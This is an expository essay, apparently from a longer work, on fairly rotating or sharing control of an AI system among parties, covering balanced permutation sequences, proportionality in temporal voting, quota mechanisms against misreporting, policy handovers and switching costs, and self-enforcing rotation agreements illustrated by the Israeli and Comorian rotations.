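A guarantee that holds only at the end is of little use to a party that doubts the agreement will last that long. In *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) look for sequences that are fair after every round. They study groups, such as housemates sharing daily chores, in which each party receives one item per day, there are as many items as parties, and everyone agrees on which items are better. The same problem arises when an AI system handles requests from four regions in an order that changes every week.

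Nobody has said how much better first place is than second. A result is fair regardless of that difference only if every region has had every place exactly once, which takes four weeks. Many sequences achieve this, including the fixed rotation used by the fishers of Alanya, but they differ in which places each region has had before the four weeks are up.

| Region | Places in weeks 1 to 4, fixed rotation | Places in weeks 1 to 4, balanced sequence |
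|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

After two weeks of the fixed rotation, region 1 has had the two best places and region 3 the two worst. With the balanced sequence, every region has had one of the two best places after two weeks, and at least two of the three best after three weeks.

Adams and Segal-Halevi call a sequence for n parties fully balanced if, after each day t, every party has had at least j items from the top jn/t (rounded up), for every j from 1 to t. They found such sequences for every n up to 11, but none exists for 12 parties or for any n above 61. A slightly looser condition can also be met for 12 parties, but not for any n above 108.

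Even the looser condition guarantees that, after every day, each party would have at least an equal share of the total value if it could swap its worst item for another copy of its best. This holds for any values that fit the ranking. A fixed rotation among six parties doesn't meet this guarantee after two days, when one party has had only fifth and sixth place. If the first four places are worth 1 each and the last two are worth nothing, that party's equal share is 1.33, but swapping in a first place would bring it only to 1.

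Larger groups can still have a weaker form of balance, in which every party has received at least one of its top n/t items (rounded up) after t days. Nobody yet knows whether every group can have the guarantee with two swaps instead of one. Adams and Segal-Halevi cite a proof by Cookson and colleagues that envy-freeness up to one item after every day cannot be guaranteed for three or more parties, even if their preferences are identical.

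Regions that want different things can use the same sequences to decide who picks first. In week 1, region 1 would choose the question it most wants to settle, then region 2 would choose from the rest, and so on, without any region having to put numbers on its values.

### Voting on one shared decision per round

In these models, each question goes to one party and the parties' values never change. Temporal voting drops both assumptions. In each round, every voter approves some of the options and one option wins for everyone. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which it approves the winner. The voters may be people or equally weighted parties.

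*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example from language model training. Annotators compare several responses to each prompt, and developers select one as a training target. Half of the annotators prefer the most concise response, a third prefer the most detailed and a sixth prefer the most cautious. If the most popular response wins every time, the model learns only from the first group. Over 12 prompts, a proportional selection would include six concise responses, four detailed ones and two cautious ones.

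Fixed proportions like these no longer make sense when annotators who agree on one prompt disagree on the next. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) instead defines what any group of voters is owed. The group's *agreement* is the number of rounds in which all its members approve at least one option in common. Its *demand* is its agreement multiplied by its share of the voters, rounded down. If a group makes up a quarter of the voters and agrees in 12 rounds, its demand is 3.

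Three conditions of increasing strength use this number, and each applies to every possible group:

- *Justified representation* requires that if a group's demand is at least 1, some member approves the winner at least once.
- *Proportional justified representation* requires that the number of rounds in which at least one member approves the winner is no smaller than the demand.
- *Extended justified representation* requires that a single member approves the winner in at least that many rounds.

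Suppose four regions share an assistant and settle one question a month for four months. Each month region 1 approves options a and p, region 2 approves a and q, and regions 3 and 4 approve only b. Regions 1 and 2 agree in all four months and make up half of the voters, so their demand is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Regions 3 and 4 together also have a demand of 2, and each region alone has a demand of 1.

| Winners | Months in which regions 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve the winner | Strongest condition met |
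|---|---|---|
| b b b b | 0, 0, 4, 4 | None |
| a b b b | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Justified representation |
| p q b b | 1, 1, 2, 2 | Proportional justified representation |
| a a b b | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Extended justified representation |

With p q b b, regions 1 and 2 have two good months between them but neither has two of its own.

According to Elkind and colleagues, Chandak and others had already proved that every temporal election has an outcome that meets the extended condition. However, this condition protects the best-served member of a group and can neglect the rest. Suppose the agreement runs for two more months, in which region 1 joins regions 3 and 4 in approving b, and region 2 alone approves a. The sequence a b b b b b meets all three conditions. Regions 1 and 2 still have a demand of 2, which region 1 exceeds with three good months, while region 2 gets one good month in six. An agreement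 that relies on these conditions should also set a minimum for each party.

A more generous definition of demand, which let a group claim its share of all the rounds as long as it agreed in at least that many, could not always be satisfied. Elkind and colleagues describe an election with six voters and three rounds. In the first round, every pair of voters has an option that only those two approve, and in the other rounds each voter approves only an option of their own. Every pair agrees once and makes up a third of the voters, so under the generous definition it could claim one round. But the three winners can satisfy at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 voters, which leaves at least one pair without the round it could claim. Under the actual definition, a pair's demand is 1 × 1/3, which rounds down to zero.

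### Choosing winners without knowing the future

The parties may not know in January what they will disagree about in June. Perpetual voting rules, which Hazon and colleagues credit Martin Lackner with introducing in 2020, take earlier decisions into account to treat voters fairly over time. One simple rule gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of earlier rounds in which the voter approved the winner. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins.

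In the example with four regions, all the weights start at 1, so a and b tie with 2 each. If the tie goes to b, the weights of regions 3 and 4 fall to 1/2, and a wins the second month by 2 to 1. The same thing happens in months 3 and 4, after which every region has had two good months and has a weight of 1/3. Region 1 then changes sides, so b wins months 5 and 6 with the support of three regions. The regions finish with 4, 2, 4 and 4 good months. Region 2 does better than with the schedule a b b b b b, and nobody had to predict region 1's change.

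Rankings are harder to work with than approvals. A voter's second choice may be nearly as good as its first in one round and unacceptable in the next, so a ranking doesn't show where the voter's approval stops. Hazon and colleagues ask for outcomes that remain proportional wherever that cutoff is placed. Even with the same cutoff for all voters and rounds, no rule can always meet the extended condition for every cutoff. A rule can meet the proportional condition, but only if it has all the rankings in advance. If a group agrees in every round, a rule needs only the number of rounds in advance to protect it, even when the cutoff changes from round to round. A designer who can choose the ballot should probably ask for approvals.

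### Stronger conditions from 2025

A group's demand depends on how often all its members agree, so one frequent dissenter can reduce it to zero. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) proposes a condition called EJR+ that also counts partial agreement. Suppose that in each of τ rounds, at least σ members of a group approve a common option. EJR+ then requires that, for every round in which the whole group agrees, either the winner is an option they all approve, or some member approves the winner in at least τσ/n rounds overall (rounded down), where n is the number of voters.

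With six user groups and six rounds, for example, groups 1, 2 and 3 might all approve a common option in round 1. After that, groups 1 and 2 share an option in rounds 2 and 5, groups 1 and 3 in rounds 3 and 6, and groups 2 and 3 in round 4. The trio agrees only once, so its ordinary demand is 1 × 1/2, which rounds down to zero, and no smaller group within it can demand more than one round. But in every round at least two of the three agree, and 6 × 2/6 = 2. EJR+ therefore requires either that the trio's common option win in round 1 or that one of the three have at least two good rounds.

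Phillips and colleagues prove that every election has an outcome that meets EJR+ and that a computer can find one in a reasonable time. A computer can also quickly check whether an outcome meets EJR+, while checking any of the three older conditions is hard in general. Phillips and colleagues add a second condition, full justified representation. Like EJR+, it is stronger than the extended condition and can always be met.

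Their results show that a plain timetable can protect groups in one sense. If the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of voters, and every voter approves at least one option in every round, then letting the voters take turns choosing the winner meets a strong version of the proportional condition. However, taking turns does not search for options, such as option a, that would please two regions at once.

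### Misreporting

A rule that rewards voters for past losses gives them a reason to hide their wins. In months 5 and 6 of the example, option b would win even without region 1's vote. If region 1 claimed to approve only p, it would still get b and enter month 7 with a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/5.

*Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) shows that no voter can gain by misreporting if the option with the most approvals wins every round. A voter's ballot affects only the current round, and withholding support can only hurt an option the voter likes. But the same minority can lose every round, as with majority rule. Rules that maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off voter avoid this result, but no such rule is immune to misreporting unless it uses chance. If every voter approves something in every round, a suitable tie-breaking rule at least prevents the most obvious manipulations.

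Approvals also don't express how much a party cares. If the designer asks for this too and gives contested decisions to whoever claims to care more, every party has reason to call every decision vital. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this by giving each party a quota for each kind of report. The designer works out how often a party can be expected to have each kind of preference. Each party then reports its preferences on all the decisions at once, and its reports must match those frequencies. The designer applies the agreed rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

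Suppose two parties disagree about every one of 20 decisions. Winning a decision is worth 3 to a party if its stake is strong and 1 if it is weak, and strong and weak stakes are equally likely. The agreed rule gives the decision to the party with the stronger stake and settles ties by a coin toss. Without a budget for strong claims, both parties would claim a strong stake every time, so a coin toss would settle every decision. Each party would win half of the decisions, for an average of 1 per decision, the same as if they alternated.

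Suppose each party must claim a strong stake exactly ten times. If the other party's claims look random to it, a party wins 3/4 of the decisions on which it claims a strong stake and 1/4 of the others. A claim therefore adds 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to the party's expected payoff when the stake is strong and 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 when it is weak. Since the number of claims is fixed, the party does best to use them where they are true. If both parties report truthfully, each gets an average of 1.25 per decision, a quarter more than from alternating.

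The method can also give the parties unequal shares. If party 1 wins seven in ten ties, it wins 60 per cent of all decisions. Party 1 then averages 1.45 and party 2 averages 1.05, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 under a 60–40 timetable. To settle ties without chance, the designer can wait for all the reports and then divide the tied decisions in the agreed ratio.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. According to their abstract, every equilibrium of the scheme approaches the intended payoffs, so the parties can't settle into a worse pattern of claims. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined scheme for the special case of two parties who trade identical goods, in which the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions.

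### Few decisions, wrong budgets and linked stakes

These results depend on assumptions that *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) sets out. The agreed rule must be efficient on average. Each party knows its preferences on all the decisions when it reports, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each decision. The designer knows how often each preference occurs, and preferences are independent across parties and decisions.

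When there are few decisions, a party's real stakes often don't fit its budget. With four decisions and a budget of two strong claims, a party has exactly two strong stakes only 37.5 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time it has to misstate at least one. On average it misstates 19 per cent of its stakes with four decisions, 9 per cent with 20 and 4 per cent with 100.

Budgets with more than two categories can lead a party to misstate more preferences than the budget requires. In an example adapted from Ball and colleagues, a user group must ask for a concise, a detailed and a cautious answer once each over three prompts, but it wants concise, concise and detailed answers, in that order. It could misstate only one preference by asking for a cautious answer to the second prompt. But if a cautious answer would be useless there, the group does better to misstate two, by asking for a detailed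 answer to the second prompt and a cautious one to the third.

Ball and colleagues use this case to correct the original theorem. The number of misstatements can be up to the unavoidable minimum multiplied by one less than the number of categories. The proportion of misstatements still falls towards zero as decisions are added, so the main conclusion stands. With two categories, the number can't exceed the minimum, which is a good reason to offer parties only "strong" and "weak".

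If a party's stakes are strong 30 per cent of the time but its budget requires it to claim strong stakes 50 per cent of the time, it has to exaggerate in about a fifth of all decisions, however many there are. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, compare such budgets to a mandatory grading curve, which forces inaccurate grades when a class is unusually strong. They derive a limit on the resulting errors that no other method without payments can improve on. They also find that budgets are robust to what the parties believe about each other, so a designer should put most effort into estimating how often each party's stakes are strong.

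A quota can lose its benefit when a party's stakes are correlated across decisions. Suppose that every decision in the agreement is important to party 1 if there is an epidemic, and none is otherwise. Party 1 must claim a strong stake in half of the decisions either way, so its claims reveal nothing. If party 2 is in the same position, both average 1 per decision in the earlier example, no more than they would get by alternating. If stakes stay high or low for long periods, a designer should link decisions over a span that covers several such periods, or not use a budget.

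### When a quota scheme does better than a timetable

How much the parties gain from a quota scheme depends mainly on whether they care about the same rounds. The table uses the earlier stakes of 3 and 1, with strong stakes in half of the decisions. It assumes that claims are truthful and that the order of turns is unrelated to the stakes.

| How the parties' stakes line up | Average for each party from alternating | Average for each party with limited strong claims |
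|---|---|---|
| Each party's strong stakes fall where the other's are weak | 1 | 1.5 |
| The stakes are unrelated | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both have strong stakes in the same decisions | 1 | 1 |

If both parties care most about the epidemic months, they make strong claims in the same months and have nothing to trade. A timetable that gives those months more weight is then simpler than a quota scheme and works as well. If party 1 cares most about month 6 and party 2 about month 9, weighting the months can't help, but a quota scheme can give each party the month it wants.

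Parties with too few decisions for a budget of claims can still get some of this gain by swapping turns. In the ten-month timetable that repeats A B A B A, policy A runs in month 6 and B in month 9. If party 1 cares more about month 9 and party 2 more about month 6, they can swap them, and each keeps its agreed number of months. Neither has to believe what the other says about its stakes, because each can refuse a swap that doesn't suit it. But the swap raises the largest lag from 0.4 of a slot to 1.2, in month 7, so party 1 has to trust that it will get its later months.

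## Handing over between policies and keeping the agreement

Under a schedule, a party accepts the other side's policy now in return for turns of its own later. The value of those turns depends on what condition the previous policy leaves the system in and whether the other parties still have a reason to cooperate when the turn comes.

### Switching between tasks and within them

The easiest time to hand over is between complete tasks. If an assistant answers one customer under policy A and the next under policy B, the second answer doesn't depend on the first. AI researchers call a complete run from a fresh start an episode. Under a *mixture policy*, the system picks one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixture of two policies, chosen with probabilities of 65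 and 35 per cent. On average, this mixture does better on both objectives than a third policy used in every episode. A system could get the same averages without random choice by using the first policy in 13 episodes out of 20 and the second in the other seven.

The same paper notes that such varied behavior may not suit every application. Much depends on whether a party judges the system by each episode or by the average of many. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with commuters who choose between a fast, expensive taxi and a slow, cheap train. A commuter with a monthly budget who needs to be on time three days in four can mix the two, but one who can't be late on any day can't use a mix that includes a late train. A party like the second commuter needs every policy on the list to be acceptable, because no schedule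 can make up for one that isn't.

Switching policies within a task is harder because the outgoing policy's actions affect what the incoming one can do. Suppose policy A uses up a hospital's annual overtime budget in its first month. Policy B then has no overtime to assign, and a month of policy B may be worth 6 to party 2 instead of 10. The parties can prevent this by dividing the budget in advance in proportion to the months each policy gets. They can't easily divide a half-negotiated contract, so it is usually better to let the old policy finish what it started and give only new tasks to the new policy. Both policies then run side by side for a while, and the parties should count tasks instead of days against each share.

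Some tasks are too long for that. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) studies systems that have two targets to reach and whose actions after reaching one still affect the other. A policy that looks only at the current situation can fall short of the best result, which a policy can achieve if it changes its behavior according to which target the system has already reached. A designer who has to switch policies in the middle of a long task could similarly tie the handover to a milestone, such as a finished staff roster, instead of a date.

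Another method, from *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), reaches a target mix of long-run behavior with only two policies and one switch between them at a random time. The switch happens at a finite time with probability one, but that doesn't give a waiting party a date by which its policy will be running, so parties who need a firm date should fix one in advance. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) criticizes an earlier method of this kind on similar grounds, and adds that the system has to track whether the switch has happened.

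### Replacing the coin with a record

A system that tosses a coin at one point in its work can often use a record of its past instead. In the earlier delivery example, the system can turn north on every odd visit to the first junction and south on every even one. Half the trips go each way, as with the coin, and each trip still follows a single policy. For a 60 per cent share, the system would turn north on the first, third and fifth of every five visits.

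*Dynamic Server Allocation over Time Varying Channels with Switchover Delay* (2012) studies a server that loses time whenever it switches, and notes that time-sharing between deterministic policies can produce the same long-run frequencies of situations and actions as a random policy.

Replacing a coin flip with alternation works only if the system keeps returning to the same situation. It can also go wrong when visits follow a pattern. If the delivery system passes the junction once every morning and once every evening, alternation gives one party all the mornings and the other all the evenings, which a coin flip would not do. The designer can avoid this by counting morning and evening visits separately and alternating within each.

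The record also has to survive the handover. In *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020), Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues study systems that can't fully observe their situation. In one test case, a space shuttle carries goods between two stations and sees a station only when facing it. In empty space, it has to infer from its history which station comes next. Randomness can partly replace memory. In a small example, every policy without memory or randomness reaches its goal at most half of the time, while any policy that gives both available actions some probability always reaches it eventually.

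Removing the coin therefore requires restoring some memory. Winterer and colleagues do this by splitting situations that look alike according to what came just before. In the delivery example, "at the junction, last turned north" and "at the junction, last turned south" become different situations, each with its own fixed action.

Computing the best deterministic policy from scratch can be hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) looks for policies that earn as much as possible within a cost limit. If the limit applies to the average cost, a computer can find the best random policy quickly. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The difficulty resembles that of packing a knapsack when each item has to go in whole or stay out.

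McMahan's approximation gives the system a running target, which records how much it must still earn on average. Suppose the target is 6 units, the next action earns 2, and two situations are equally likely to follow. The system then needs an average of 4 from those situations, and may set targets of 3 and 5 if that is the best way to reach that average. Rounding the targets lets the algorithm find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time.

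Two parties could use this method to maximize one party's payoff while limiting the other's loss. Three parties would need two limits, and McMahan notes that with more than one limit, even a good approximation is infeasible to compute in general. Switching between complete policies already on the list avoids this computation.

### Handover costs and slot length

Handovers take work even when they go smoothly. Suppose each party loses 2 units per handover from retraining staff and confirming that the system has changed over. The repeating order A B A B A has four handovers in every five slots, because each cycle begins and ends with A.

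| Length of a slot | Handover cost per month, each party | Party 1's monthly average | Party 2's monthly average | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 months |
| One month | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 months |
| Two months | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 months |
| Four months | 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 months |

Doubling the length of each slot halves the cost of handovers and doubles the lag. With 12-day slots, handovers would cost each party 4 units a month, which is all it gains from the agreement. Parties who trust each other can save money with long slots, but a party that doubts it will get its later turns may prefer shorter slots, even if it pays for more handovers.

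The designer can also change the order. With one-month slots, A A B B A has two handovers every five months, since the last A runs on into the next cycle. Handovers are as frequent as in A B A B A with two-month slots, and the largest lag is the same, but everyone is even after five months instead of ten. A A A B B also has two handovers every five months, but its largest lag is 1.2 months, so it is better to start in the middle of A's block than at the beginning.

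Handover costs also limit the earlier remedy for impatience, shortening the slots. *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) studies players who incur a fixed cost whenever they change actions, and compares that cost with the payoff from a single period. For example, the cost of changing prices may be trivial next to a firm's profits over many years but large next to one day's profits.

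In their model, a loss of ε in every period adds up to ε/(1 − δ) on the scale of average payoffs, where party 1 expects 6. If party 1 loses 0.1 on that scale from one handover, it loses 1 from a handover in every slot when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.99, it loses 10, as much as it would get if policy A ran all the time.

Lipman and Wang find that patient players can sustain the usual payoffs if the cost of switching is small compared with one period's payoff. A large cost changes what they can sustain. In one coordination game, two players get 3 each if both choose option a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Without switching costs, patient players can sustain any equal payoffs between 0.75 and 3. As the cost grows relative to one period's payoff, the range expands to every pair of payoffs between 0 and 3, including unequal ones.

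The new outcomes are possible partly because punishment becomes harsher. Without switching costs, a player could protect itself by varying its actions unpredictably. A switching cost just over two periods' worth of the largest relevant gain is enough to make that defense not worth using. Players can also reduce their own payoffs by switching back and forth. An AI agreement with high switching costs can therefore settle into a bad pattern that would otherwise be unstable.

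Players can reduce the effect by treating several periods as one block and changing their actions only between blocks, which amounts to using longer slots. This fails in an extreme case that Lipman and Wang also analyze, where players care only about their long-run average payoff and each change lowers that average by a fixed amount. Players then change actions only a limited number of times and settle on one outcome forever. Permanent alternation between policies A and B would then be impossible, and party 1 would never accept B for good.

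Fudenberg and Maskin's method of avoiding a lottery is less useful in such cases. Lipman and Wang point out that it needs many changes of action, which are hard to sustain when each change reduces payoffs. If a handover loses more value than a slot provides, an occasional lottery may be better.

### Acts that the next policy cannot undo

Some acts have effects that last beyond the slot in which they happen. Suppose that in month 1 policy A can cancel the lease on a building that policy B needs. Cancelling saves 2 units for party 1 and cuts the value of every later month of B from 10 to 5 for party 2. Over five months of A B A B A, party 1's total rises from 30 to 32 and party 2's falls from 20 to 10. The lags don't change, so an auditor who only counted months would find nothing wrong.

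Extra months can't easily fix this. At 5 units a month, party 2 would need four months out of five to get its 20 units, leaving one for party 1. A party with an early turn also has reason to act before anyone else can, and the others may respond the same way. A schedule works by averaging over similar situations that recur, and an irreversible act stops some of them from recurring.

Replacing a lottery with a schedule doesn't prevent a harmful policy from running. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives a water-management example in which a random policy would have catastrophic results for a nearby town. It recommends a deterministic policy, which may change over time, when the users' preferences are known and don't reduce to a weighted sum of the objectives. But if a schedule runs a flood-causing policy in month 4, the town will flood that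 month, so the parties have to exclude such policies from the schedule.

They have several ways to deal with less drastic acts.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bar irreversible acts under every policy | The parties can agree on the forbidden acts before the first slot | It also rules out useful acts, such as building a clinic |
| Require every party's consent | Useful acts can go ahead | Each party can demand a price for agreeing |
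| Delay each act until the other party has had a turn | The other party can object or prepare | The system can't act quickly in an emergency |
| Make the outgoing party pay for restoration | Each policy keeps more freedom during its slot | The parties must be able to measure the damage and collect the money |

Joint consent is usually the best general rule, because it treats an irreversible act as a separate bargain. If a new clinic would be worth 8 units to party 1 and 1 to party 2, party 2 may hold out for a larger share of the gain, but both can still benefit. The parties should reserve a ban for acts that nobody could compensate for, and use restoration payments for damage that money can fix. They need to agree on the list of irreversible acts before the first slot, since whichever party is running the system will tend to call its own acts reversible.

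### When a party gains by leaving

Suppose any party can end the agreement before any slot, and every remaining slot then yields the disagreement payoffs of (2, 0). The table shows what party 1 can still expect over one five-month cycle, ignoring discounting and handover costs.

| Just before | Stay, with A A A B B | Stay, with A A B B A | Stay, with A B A B A | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
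| Slot 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Slot 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Slot 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Slot 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

With the schedule A A A B B, party 1 leaves after slot 3, so party 2 never gets a turn. With A B A B A, party 1 always does better by staying. Party 2 has no fallback, so it never gains by leaving, though it is indifferent before the last slot. A A B B A also keeps both parties in the agreement and needs half as many handovers, but party 1's smallest advantage from staying is 4 units instead of 6.

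A party's continuation payoff is what the agreement still offers it from a given date on. A schedule is self-enforcing if no party's continuation payoff ever falls below that party's fallback. The single draw that the schedule replaces fails this test when it picks policy B, which happens in four cases out of ten. Party 1 can then expect nothing from the agreement and leaves at once unless an outsider enforces the result.

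If the parties can't change the order, they can ask for a deposit. Party 1 gains 4 units by leaving after slot 3 of A A A B B, so a deposit slightly larger than that would keep it in the agreement. A cost of returning to the old system would have the same effect, which may be one way switching costs help. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024), in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*, find that switching costs can benefit a player in finite or discounted games, though they hurt in infinitely long games without discounting.

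A known final slot can make an agreement collapse when every party has a fallback. Suppose party 2's fallback is worth 1 per slot and the order is A B A B A. Before slot 5, party 2 can get 0 by staying or 1 by leaving, so it leaves. Party 1 foresees this before slot 4. Staying would give it 0 in slot 4 and 2 in slot 5, while leaving would give it 2 in both, so it leaves. The same reasoning applies to each earlier slot, back to the first, so party 2 never signs.

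The parties can avoid this by repeating the cycle with no fixed end. As long as δ is at least 0.4, each party then always expects more from staying than from its fallback. The agreement would hold even with a 60 per cent chance of ending after each slot, provided that nobody knows in advance which slot will be the last.

### Keeping continuation payoffs close to the agreed average

The exact timetable from Fudenberg and Maskin's first lemma leaves party 1 with a continuation payoff of 4.5 after slot 3. If a better outside system raised party 1's fallback from 2 to 5 after signing, party 1 would leave.

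Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem with their second lemma. If the parties are patient enough, some fixed sequence delivers the agreed payoffs exactly and keeps every continuation payoff within any chosen distance of them. To build it, the designer finds several short cycles of policies whose average payoffs are close to the agreed ones, then applies the first lemma's algorithm to the cycles instead of to individual policies. Because every cycle's average is close to the agreed payoffs, the continuation payoffs stay close to them too.

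In the running example with δ = 0.9, the cycle A B A B A is worth 6.02 to party 1 and B A B A A is worth 5.58. A mix of 95 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second, measured by discounted weight, gives party 1 exactly 6. The algorithm runs the first cycle five times, then the second once, and continues to mix the two. Party 1's continuation payoff now stays above 5.2 at every date and party 2's stays above 3.2, so the agreement would hold even when party 1's fallback rises to 5.

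Fudenberg and Maskin use such sequences to show that patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the worst payoff the others can impose. If a player breaks the agreement, the others hold it to that worst payoff for a fixed number of periods. Play then moves to a new sequence that gives the punishers a small bonus and the offender none, so everyone has a reason to carry out the punishment. With three or more players, the proof works only if the available payoffs vary enough that one player can be rewarded without rewarding another.

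Dasgupta and Ghosh work out how much patience this takes in a game where two players can each cooperate or not. Each gets 5 if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, while the other gets 9 if it is player 1 or 7 if it is player 2. If neither cooperates, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2, which are the disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargain is worth 5.7 to player 1 and 4.125 to player 2. They reach it by both cooperating for 82.5 per cent of the discounted time and having only player 2 cooperate for the rest.

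A timetable can sustain this bargain if δ is at least 0.731 and any breach ends cooperation for good. Player 2's continuation payoff then moves between about 2.7 and 4.6, always above its fallback of 2. This minimum for δ comes from the temptation to cheat while the other player cooperates, which is one reason to prevent parties from changing the system during someone else's slot. Parties with monthly slots should normally meet it, since a δ of 0.731 would mean discounting a benefit two months away by almost half.

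Dasgupta and Ghosh also improve on Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments, which grow longer as players become more patient, by keeping the length fixed. A contract could copy this by suspending an offender for, say, three slots and then letting them return on slightly worse terms.

These results apply to one combination of payoffs at a time. Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, gives an example in which the payoffs that players can sustain without public randomization never form a convex set, however patient the players are, so two bargains may both be sustainable while some average of them is not. In the same example, if players use only fixed actions, a sustainable bargain can become unsustainable when they become more patient. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Maskin's result, because the patience it requires depends on the bargain, so some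 bargains may still be unsustainable at any given discount factor.

A designer should therefore compute the continuation payoffs of the actual timetable and not assume that a compromise between two stable timetables will hold. A public draw would make the payoffs in between sustainable, but rival companies may find it hard to arrange. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that players can create a joint lottery by communicating, though antitrust rules may forbid firms to do so.

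The parties may not know each other's discount factors either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies agreements that hold even when the exact discount factors are unknown. Many agreements meet this condition when players can see everything the others do, but fewer do as monitoring gets worse, because random actions are hard to enforce without exact discount factors. A published timetable and a public log of which policy ran in each slot would help the parties monitor the agreement without relying on random actions.

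### Parties that control the rules during their turn

The calculations so far assume that a party can only stay or leave. A party in power may also be able to change the rules, and two political rotations broke down this way.

In April 2020, after three inconclusive elections in Israel, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz agreed that Netanyahu would serve as prime minister for 18 months and Gantz would take over in November 2021. If Netanyahu's side dissolved parliament early, Gantz would become prime minister at once. But this protection didn't cover a failure to pass a budget, which would dissolve parliament automatically and leave Netanyahu in office until a new government was in place. The agreement called for a two-year budget, but Netanyahu's party insisted on one for 2020 alone. Parliament was dissolved when it missed the budget deadline in December 2020, and Gantz never became prime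 minister.

The order was like A A A B B, with one handover and no later turn for Netanyahu to look forward to. He also didn't have to break the agreement openly, because failing to act was enough. A default that favored the waiting party would have removed the incentive not to act. Under Israel's next rotation deal, between Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, the coalition's collapse in 2022 instead made Lapid caretaker prime minister more than a year before his scheduled turn. Rotation can also go as planned, as it did in 1986 when Shimon Peres handed over to Yitzhak Shamir.

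The Comoros, a state of three main islands in the Indian Ocean, adopted a rotating presidency in 2001 after two of the islands tried to secede. Each island would hold the office for four years. Grande Comore went first in 2002, followed by Anjouan in 2006. During Anjouan's turn, a referendum lengthened the term to five years, and Mohéli had to wait until 2011. The presidency returned to Grande Comore in 2016 under Azali Assoumani, who had also served the first term.

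Anjouan's next turn was due in 2021. But in 2018, Azali's government held a referendum on a constitution that let a president serve two terms in a row. The opposition boycotted the vote. Azali won elections in 2019 and 2024. By May 2024, Grande Comore had held the presidency for 12 of the 22 years since 2002, while an equal share would have been a little over seven.

The Comorian rotation survived three handovers between islands, so a repeated cycle seems to give parties a reason to cooperate. The rotation failed because whoever held the current slot could change the length and order of the slots. In both countries, the waiting party could not block a change that affected its turn.

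An AI schedule needs protection against the same two moves. The party whose policy is running should not hold the only credentials for switching policies, and any change to the timetable should require the consent of every party still waiting for a turn. The agreement should also specify what happens if a required step, such as renewing a license or approving a software update, is missed. If control then passes to the party with the largest lag, the party in power has no reason to let the deadline pass.

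## Splitting regions or user groups, and the effects between them

Parties that doubt they will ever get their turn under a schedule can split the population instead, with policy A serving 60 per cent of the people and policy B the rest. Both policies run at the same time, so there is no handover to sabotage and no discount factor to argue about. The difficulties arise because people in each group care about and deal with people in the other.

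### Choosing the groups

The designer first has to choose how to divide the population. The usual options differ in who assigns people to groups and how easily people can move between them.

| Unit of division | Who assigns people | How people can move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or region | The operator, from location or account details | By moving house, or by appearing to be elsewhere | Some residents disagree with their government |
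| Institution, such as a school or hospital | The institution's managers | By changing school or employer | Pupils, patients and staff may have little say |
| Age group | The operator, from a stated or estimated age | By getting older, or by proving their age | The operator can get someone's age wrong |
| Chosen community, such as an online forum | People themselves | Freely | The numbers may not match the agreed shares |

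Letting people choose their policy differs from assigning them one to fill an agreed share. Suppose the parties agree that A will cover 60 per cent of people and B the rest. If 60 per cent of people want A and the rest want B, free choice produces those shares. But if region 1 holds 80 per cent of the people, all of whom want A, and everyone in region 2 wants B, the designer would have to impose B on a quarter of region 1 to keep A at 60 per cent.

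Before doing that, the parties should ask why they wanted the 60 per cent. They agreed on it as a compromise when one policy had to serve everyone. If party 2 cares only about region 2, imposing B on people in region 1 doesn't benefit party 2, and the parties may as well drop the share and let each region have its own policy. The share still matters if party 2 has a stake in how the system treats people in region 1.

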